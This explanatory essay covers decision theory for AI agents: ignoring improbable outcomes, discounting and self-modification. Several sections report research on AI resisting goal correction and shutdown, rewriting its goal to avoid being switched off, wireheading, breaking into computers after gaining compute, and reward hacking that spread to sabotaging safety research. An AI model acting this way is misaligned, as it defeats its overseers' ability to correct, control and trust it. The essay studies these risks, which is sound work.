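A bounded agent has a much simpler reason to ignore an unlikely branch, since checking it takes time the agent could spend on something else. Ignoring the branch for this reason doesn't change the agent's goal or its theory of choice. If its utilities run from 0 to 100, the agent can also calculate how much harm the shortcut could do. Skipping branches with a combined probability of one in 10,000, and counting them as zero, lowers its estimate for any act by at most 0.01, so the act it chooses can't be more than 0.01 worse than the best one.

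That guarantee doesn't hold with unbounded utilities, because any branch, however improbable, might contain a payoff large enough to change the decision. The agent may still have good practical reasons to ignore the mugger. One LessWrong commenter argued that many other extremely unlikely offers have payoffs just as high, so it makes little sense to act on this one. An agent whose estimates are accurate only to one in a million also can't tell a chance of one in 10^15 from one in 10^30, so its estimate of the offer's value could easily be off by a factor of 10^15.

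In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala argues that expected utility makes sense for a single gamble because people face many gambles and the results average out over a lifetime. An agent could therefore ignore a probability so small that it would expect the event to happen less than once in all the similar deals of its life. In Sotala's example, each deal offers a 10^−21 chance of 10^100 happy lives. Someone who accepted one every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, with a 0.999999999998 chance that none would succeed.

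Sotala illustrates the rule with an agent that has 1,000 units of time and three actions it can repeat:

| Action | Time it takes | Chance of paying off | Expected utility each time | Expected number of payoffs | Total under Sotala's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 10^14 | Unimaginably large | About 3 × 10^−12 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

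The agent chooses C. It already knows B's chance of paying off and B's expected utility when it sets B's value to zero, so the rule doesn't really save computation. Sotala's rule is a threshold in the theory of rational choice, like Monton's, and its level depends on the agent's lifespan rather than its processing speed.

The reason is open to doubt. Kosonen agrees that the usual long-run argument for expected utility fails when the payoffs are too rare to average out, but expected utility can also be defended from axioms about consistent preferences, which don't require any gamble to be repeated. Sotala also wasn't sure whose lifetime should count. A risk that will probably never affect a given person may harm thousands in a large population, so a designer who cares about everyone would need a much lower threshold for ignoring risks.

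Commenters found that this threshold has the same problems as others. One imagined a person whose unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Each disease alone is too unlikely to count, but if the risks are independent, the person has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The same commenter compared a catastrophe that happens every 79.99 years with one that happens every 80.01 years. Under the rule, someone who expects to live 80 years would devote everything to preventing the first and ignore the second. Sotala admitted that a cut-off of one expected event was probably too high, since people who followed it wouldn't wear seat belts, and didn't know how to choose a lower one.

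A cut-off that depends only on how much computation a branch requires avoids some of this, because the agent can check a branch whenever the stakes seem to justify it. But it provides no rule for what to do after checking. One LessWrong commenter accepted that skipping unlikely outcomes was a good heuristic for a limited machine, but objected that a decision theory should still work when the machine has computation to spare. If such a machine examines the mugger's offer carefully and still estimates a one in 10^15 chance of 10^18 days, an unbounded goal and the ordinary theory of choice imply that it should pay.

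### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show why no repair is likely to satisfy everyone. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

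Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Any theory of how good such tickets are must therefore have one of three unwelcome results. Under a reckless theory, it is better to give up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous. Under a timid theory, a tiny increase in risk is sometimes not worth taking, however much it would increase the prize. Under a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

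The table shows where each agent stops. The bounded agent's utility for y years is 1 − e^(−y/1,000), and the threshold agent ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 10,000.

| Agent | Trades it accepts | Ticket it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | 4 | 10,000 years, with a probability of 0.996 |
| Plain total of years, with a threshold | 9,205 | 10^9,205 years, with a probability of about one in 10,000 |
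| Plain total of years, no threshold | 50,000 | 10^50,000 years, with a probability below one in 10^21 |

The bounded agent is timid here, but in a way many people could accept, even though it would refuse a million times as many years for an extra 0.1% risk. The threshold agent is also timid, because no prize would persuade it to make one more trade, but by then it has already accepted a ticket that will almost certainly leave it dead by morning. A threshold prevents recklessness only below the chosen probability, and lowering the threshold to Monton's figure would let the agent make about 35,000 trades.

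Timidity is harder to accept when other people's lives are at stake. Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, then change it in steps. Each step multiplies the number saved by 10 in 99% of the cases where the rescue goes ahead, and saves one person fewer in the other 1%. Every step looks clearly better. After 1,000 steps, the chance of saving anyone has fallen to 9.9%, but the number saved has risen to 10^1,003. An agent that prefers the original 10% chance must reject at least one step, unless its preferences are non-transitive.

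Beckstead and Thomas argue that if designers are unsure which theory is right and have the agent handle this uncertainty by maximising expected utility, giving any weight at all to a reckless theory makes the agent reckless. Non-transitive preferences create a different problem, because an agent that prefers each new ticket to the last, and the first ticket to the final one, might pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the ticket it started with.

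*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to the paradox, argues that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is reasonable advice for a person offered the devil's tickets, but a designer has to give a machine some way of deciding when to set the theory aside, and the machine will still either accept or refuse each ticket.

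The trilemma concerns the standard an agent is trying to meet, so skipping unlikely branches to save work doesn't resolve it either. An agent with limited computation that wants as many years as possible, and skips anything less likely than one in 10,000, would stop after 9,205 trades, just as the threshold agent does. But stopping there is an error by its own standard, and it should make the other 40,795 trades as soon as it has enough computation to check them.

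## What happens when the agent gains computing power or rewrites itself

With more computing power, an agent can go back to the branches it skipped, but it will do so only if skipping them was part of its method. This was Tyler's main argument against putting discounting in a machine's ultimate goal. A machine that improves itself replaces its methods but keeps its goal, which is the part its designer wants it to preserve. A shortcut in the goal, such as a discount, therefore remains after the computing limit that justified it is gone.

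A discount factor in the goal can keep an agent from gaining computing power. Suppose a faster processor costs 10 now and brings in 1 at every later step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values those later gains at 99 and buys the processor. An agent with a factor of 0.9 values them at 9 and doesn't. If the designer chose 0.9 because the agent lacked the computing power to plan far ahead, that choice now keeps the agent from buying the processor it needs to do so. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) lists a very high discount rate (equivalent to a very low discount factor) among the reasons a superintelligence might not develop a technology.

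### Why an agent would protect its goal

Tyler's argument works only if an agent that could change its goal keeps it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all advanced systems will try to protect their utility functions from modification. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom's explanation is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

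Suppose a patient agent must choose between 10 at step 1 and 30 at step 6, and is considering whether to give itself a discount factor of 0.8. It judges the change by its present goal and refuses, because it would then take the 10. An agent that already has the factor of 0.8 would refuse to become patient, because it would then take the 30, which it now values at only 9.83. Judging changes by the present goal therefore preserves a mistaken goal just as well as a good one.

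The argument applies only to final goals. As Bostrom notes, an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. Tyler wanted a machine to treat discounting as a subgoal that it could revise in this way.

Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would change its final goal. In one, the goal takes a lot of memory or processing, and the agent has a reason to delete any part of its utility function that uses more resources than it is likely to be worth. For example, suppose a robot's goal includes detailed provisions for helping shipwreck survivors, and storing them uses resources worth 0.001 units of utility a year. Each year the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting survivors, in which case the provisions would be worth 100 units. They are worth only 0.0001 units a year on average, so the robot deletes them.

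If memory later becomes a hundred times cheaper, the provisions would be worth storing again, but by then the robot no longer cares about shipwreck survivors and has no reason to restore the provisions. A temporary shortage of memory has permanently changed its goal, the outcome Tyler wanted to avoid, without a designer making the mistake. A robot that expected cheaper memory could prevent this by archiving a copy and arranging to restore it, if archiving cost little enough.

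Other agents can also give an agent a reason to change its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a machine that wants only paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. A promise to respect their wishes wouldn't convince them, because the machine would break it once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Suppose that with its old goal it has a 10% chance of staying on and would then make 1,000 paperclips, while with the new goal it has a 90% chance and would make 600. The change raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 to 540, so it is the better choice even by the old goal.

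This works only if others can see at least part of the agent's goal and the agent cares how they treat it. The agent might then change its discount factor too. For example, if partners refused to sign long contracts with an impatient agent, it could gain by making itself patient.

### A goal that refers to "now"

A commenter on "Against Discount Rates" described an agent that, at any moment, gives full weight to benefits in the next year, half weight to benefits between one and a hundred years away, and no weight to anything later. The commenter pointed out that if this agent could modify itself, it would want to replace "now" in its goal with the date of the modification, even if nobody were watching.

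Suppose at the start of 2050 the agent will have to choose between 10 units that year and 15 units in 2060. At the start of 2010 it gives both half weight, so it compares 5 with 7.5 and prefers the 15. But it can foresee that in 2050 it will compare 10 with 7.5 and take the 10. Fixing "now" at 2010 ensures that it will still want the 15 in 2050.

The agent is now consistent, but its designer may regret the change. The agent used to care about the next hundred years, whatever the current date, but now it cares about nothing after 2110. In 2109 it would not object to a project that destroyed the galaxy two years later. The moving window gave some protection against this, but the agent had good reasons of its own to remove it.

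The same change has a milder effect on an agent with a hyperbolic curve. With weights of 1/(1 + 0.1t), fixed at step 0, the agent gives step 1 about 9% less weight than step 0, but gives step 101 only 0.9% less than step 100, so it becomes more patient over time. An exponential discounter has no reason to fix "now", since the relative weights of any two dates are the same whenever it compares them. A designer who wants a discount to survive self-modification unchanged should therefore make it exponential.

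An agent that can't rewrite itself can still follow a rational policy. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists for an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent.

*Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* suggests that designers make the changes themselves. Its example is an agent whose exponential weights also extend into the past, which gives the agent Shulman's incentive to attempt time travel. At each adjustment, the designer replaces the huge weights on past events with much smaller ones and adds enough utility to offset the agent's loss, as measured by its old goal, so the agent has no reason to resist. At Yudkowsky's 5% rate, an agent that saw a one-in-10^20 chance of saving a life a thousand years ago would want compensation worth about 190 present lives. The designer can simply add that number to the agent's utility, but has to know how much the agent expects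 to lose.

### Perfectly rational agents

Several researchers have tried to prove that a rational agent will not change its goal. Hibbard (2012) showed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that a certain kind of agent won't choose to change its utility function or its discounting. He assumed that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent rewrites itself only when doing so is a strict improvement.

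Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped the requirement of a strict improvement. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the policy or the utility function that it will have at the next step. They found that the result depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

| Agent | Judges later events by | Assumes its later actions will follow | Result |
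|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present policy or its later one | Wants a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | May damage itself, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug: typing a certain command instead of a move sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hedonistic agent values this at 100, the highest possible total, so it types the command. A realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that it would then have no reason to play well, which would harm its present goal. The result doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins, because that changes what the agent observes without changing its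 goal.

In symbols, a realistic agent values an action a after a history h as:

Q(h, a) = E(u(h′) + γ × V(h′, π′))

Here h′ is the history one step later, u is the agent's present utility function, π′ is the policy that a selects for the next step, and V is the value of continuing with π′, still judged by u. E is the average over the possible observations. Suppose the agent currently chooses the best action and considers a π′ that would do worse after some observation. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting π′ would lower Q, and the agent won't adopt it. The next version therefore also chooses the best action, and so does every later version.

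The agent can still replace its methods. Everitt and colleagues mention Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it proves the rewrite would increase its expected utility. Such a machine could adopt a faster search without giving up its goal, as Tyler hoped.

The agent would replace some methods that its designer wanted. To correct mistaken beliefs, an agent often has to try actions that look bad, and one common technique is to make it act at random some of the time. Random actions usually lower expected utility according to the agent's current beliefs, so Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. It would then never discover that its beliefs were wrong. The agent would keep an exploration bonus that was part of its goal, like the one that helped the simulated birds find worms.

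Realistic agents also resist correction. If the designer wrote the wrong goal, the agent will try to stop the designer from fixing it. If the designer meant the goal to change as the agent learned more, the agent may want to stop learning. The theorem makes Tyler's argument more pressing, because the agent will protect any shortcut the designer mistakenly includes in the goal, just as it protects the rest.

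### Agents that make mistakes

No bounded agent chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model and gives the agent one of four imperfections. The agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have wrong beliefs about what will happen next, or discount the future too steeply.

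The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor of γ it can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. For each imperfection, Tětek and colleagues worked out the most the agent could lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. They measured this loss as someone living at step t would, without shrinking it for the steps already past. With a correct discount factor of 0.99, the maximum total is 100 and their formulas give these limits:

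| Imperfection | Formula for the largest loss | Example | Largest loss out of 100 | Grows with time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum total | ε = 1 | 1 at step 1, 2.7 at step 101, 55.7 at step 401, 100 from step 460 | Yes |
| Utility wrong by up to ε a step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01 | 2 | No |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε a step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.001 | 18 | No |
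| Discount factor too low | See below | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87.2 | No |

The first limit applies to the average over possible histories. All four limits describe worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do this badly.

For the discount factor, let γ* be the correct factor and γ the agent's own. Let k be −1/log₂ γ, rounded up to a whole number, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the agent's weights to halve. The loss is at most:

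(γ*^k + γ*^(k−1) − 1)/(1 − γ*) − γ*^(k−1) × (γ^k + γ^(k−1) − 1)/(γ^(k−1) × (1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9, −1/log₂ γ is 6.58, so k is 7. The first part of the formula comes to 87.35 and the second to 0.17, which leaves 87.18.

A simple choice produces this loss. An early option gives a reward of 1 at each of the first six steps, about 0.18 at step 7, and then nothing. A late option gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, both are worth 4.78, so a slight increase in the early option's reward makes the agent choose it. With a factor of 0.99, the early option is worth 6.02 and the late one 93.21. Smaller errors in the factor can also cause large losses, such as 74.6 for an agent using 0.95 and 41.7 for one using 0.98.

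The agent follows its goal perfectly and never rewrites itself into a version that would do worse by that goal, so the loss from a wrong discount factor doesn't grow. For the same reason, the loss needn't shrink. An agent can correct wrong beliefs as it observes more, but its observations give it no reason to change a wrong discount factor in its goal.

The result is different when an agent chooses imperfectly. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can earn 1 at every step by working. It works for 459 steps and then replaces itself with a version that does nothing. Measured from the start, this loses 0.99^459 × 100, or about 0.99, which is within a margin of 1 from the best possible total, even though the agent does no work from step 460 onward.

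An unlikely event can have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's first observation will be a warning light. The agent replaces itself with a version that does everything right if the light stays off and nothing useful if it comes on. The expected loss is about 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, again within the margin, but if the light comes on, the agent loses everything it could still have earned.

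Tětek and colleagues conclude that agents that choose imperfectly may lose far more if they can rewrite themselves than if they can't. This comparison assumes that an agent that can't rewrite itself stays within its margin at every step, whatever has happened so far. Without that assumption, a fixed program could also contain an instruction to stop working after step 459. Self-modification is dangerous in this model because the agent evaluates its successor from its point of view at the time of the rewrite, and the successor doesn't have to meet the same standard later.

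A shortcut in the method makes an agent's choices imperfect. Of the four problems, only imperfect choices can get worse over time, and they do so only when the goal discounts later steps, because the growth comes entirely from dividing by γ^(t−1). If an agent counts a fixed number of steps equally and starts within 1 of the best total, its expected loss from any later step onwards can't be more than 1 either. The agent that stopped after step 459 still scored close to the best total because its goal gave the later steps so little weight.

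The danger therefore comes from combining an approximate method with a discounted goal when the designer cares more about later years than the agent does. Tětek and colleagues similarly argue that the later losses hardly matter if the discounting reflects what people really want, but that self-modification becomes a serious problem if a designer added the discounting because long-term planning takes too much computation. This supports Tyler, although an agent that gives every year of a very long future equal weight would find it much harder to stay within 1 of the best total.

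A designer could also make the agent much more careful about rewriting itself than about ordinary choices. The Gödel machine is an extreme version of this, since it requires a proof before it rewrites itself. That requirement would rule out many good changes, but missing a few improvements does less harm than creating a bad successor.

### Restraint that disappears

Tyler wanted shortcuts to disappear as machines became more capable, but a shortcut may have been preventing problems that nobody designed it to prevent.

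Suppose a machine running a warehouse earns 1 unit of reward at every step by honest work. It could instead spend ten steps breaking into a competitor's computers, earning nothing, and then earn 2 at every step. Over n steps the break-in earns 2(n − 10), which is more than n only if n is above 20. If the machine wants to maximize its total reward, without discounting, but can search only 15 steps ahead, it works honestly, and testers will see nothing wrong. With a faster processor it searches 30 steps ahead, finds that the break-in would earn 40 and honest work only 30, and starts the break-in.

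The upgrade didn't change the machine's goal, and it was an improvement when judged by that goal. An agent that skips very unlikely branches to save computation may change in the same way, refusing Pascal's mugger until it has enough computing power to consider the offer. Bostrom warns against relying on such instrumental reasons for safe behaviour. In his example, an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as this produced the most digits, and turn against them when it didn't.

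A discount factor of 0.9 in the warehouse machine's goal would remain after the upgrade. Honest work would then be worth 10 and the break-in 6.97, however far ahead the machine could search. But if the break-in earned 3 a step instead of 2, it would be worth 10.46, and the machine would break in. The discount makes slow plans less attractive whether or not they are harmful, so it would also stop the machine from spending ten steps on a better storage system that earned 2 a step.

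Discounting also does less to restrain a growing agent than one might expect. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that discounts exponentially and keeps sending probes to gather resources from space. Seen from today, the resources gained from a probe launched in 100 million years are worth almost nothing, but so are the resources spent launching it, because the same discount applies to both. If a launch is worthwhile now, a similar one will still be worthwhile then.

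More computing power can lead an agent to do far more work on even a modest goal. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose success is worth 1, there is a 1% chance of a faulty paperclip, and each check, including any repair, cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If the effort of each check counts as a loss of 0.0005, the agent stops after two. If that loss falls to one trillionth, it makes ten checks. If there is no loss and the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops, and it may gather more resources to keep checking.

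A designer who wants the warehouse machine to stay out of other people's computers should therefore say so directly, in the goal or in a separate rule, instead of relying on the machine's short-sightedness. One risk is that the machine will protect a badly written prohibition along with the rest of its goal, but a prohibition at least addresses the behavior the designer is worried about.

### When training chooses the place

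A designer can decide what goes in an agent's goal when writing its program, but has less control when training a neural network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it earns more reward, and nobody can tell just by looking at those numbers which ones represent a goal, if any do.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that a trained network might itself search for ways to achieve some objective, and that this objective might differ from the reward. Training could favour a substitute objective that is quicker to compute, because the network has limited processing. Evolution seems to have done something similar by making animals want food instead of descendants. If this happened, training would have put a shortcut into the network's goal without anyone choosing it, and a network able to rewrite itself would have a reason to keep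 that shortcut.

That argument was largely theoretical, but later experiments have produced similar behaviour. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Heading for the end had worked perfectly throughout training, and it takes less processing than looking for a coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, so the change had not simply confused them. But their behaviour doesn't show whether reaching the end was their goal or running that way was only a learned habit.

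A 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic suggests that designers can influence how a learned shortcut affects the rest of an agent's behaviour. They trained a language model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for instance by making the tests report success without solving the problem. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including trying to sabotage AI safety research. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

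So the same shortcut, rewarded in the same way, can have very different consequences elsewhere depending on how the training presents it. The experiment doesn't show that either version of the model had an ultimate goal. A designer who watched only the programming tasks could not have told the two versions apart.

Developers can learn a little more by easing a limit before they release a system, for example by letting a language model reason for longer. If a shortcut disappears, it was probably part of the method, and they can check whether any restraint disappeared too. If the shortcut remains, it may be a goal or only a habit. The difference would matter a great deal in a system that could rewrite itself, because such a system would have a reason to protect its goals but not its habits.
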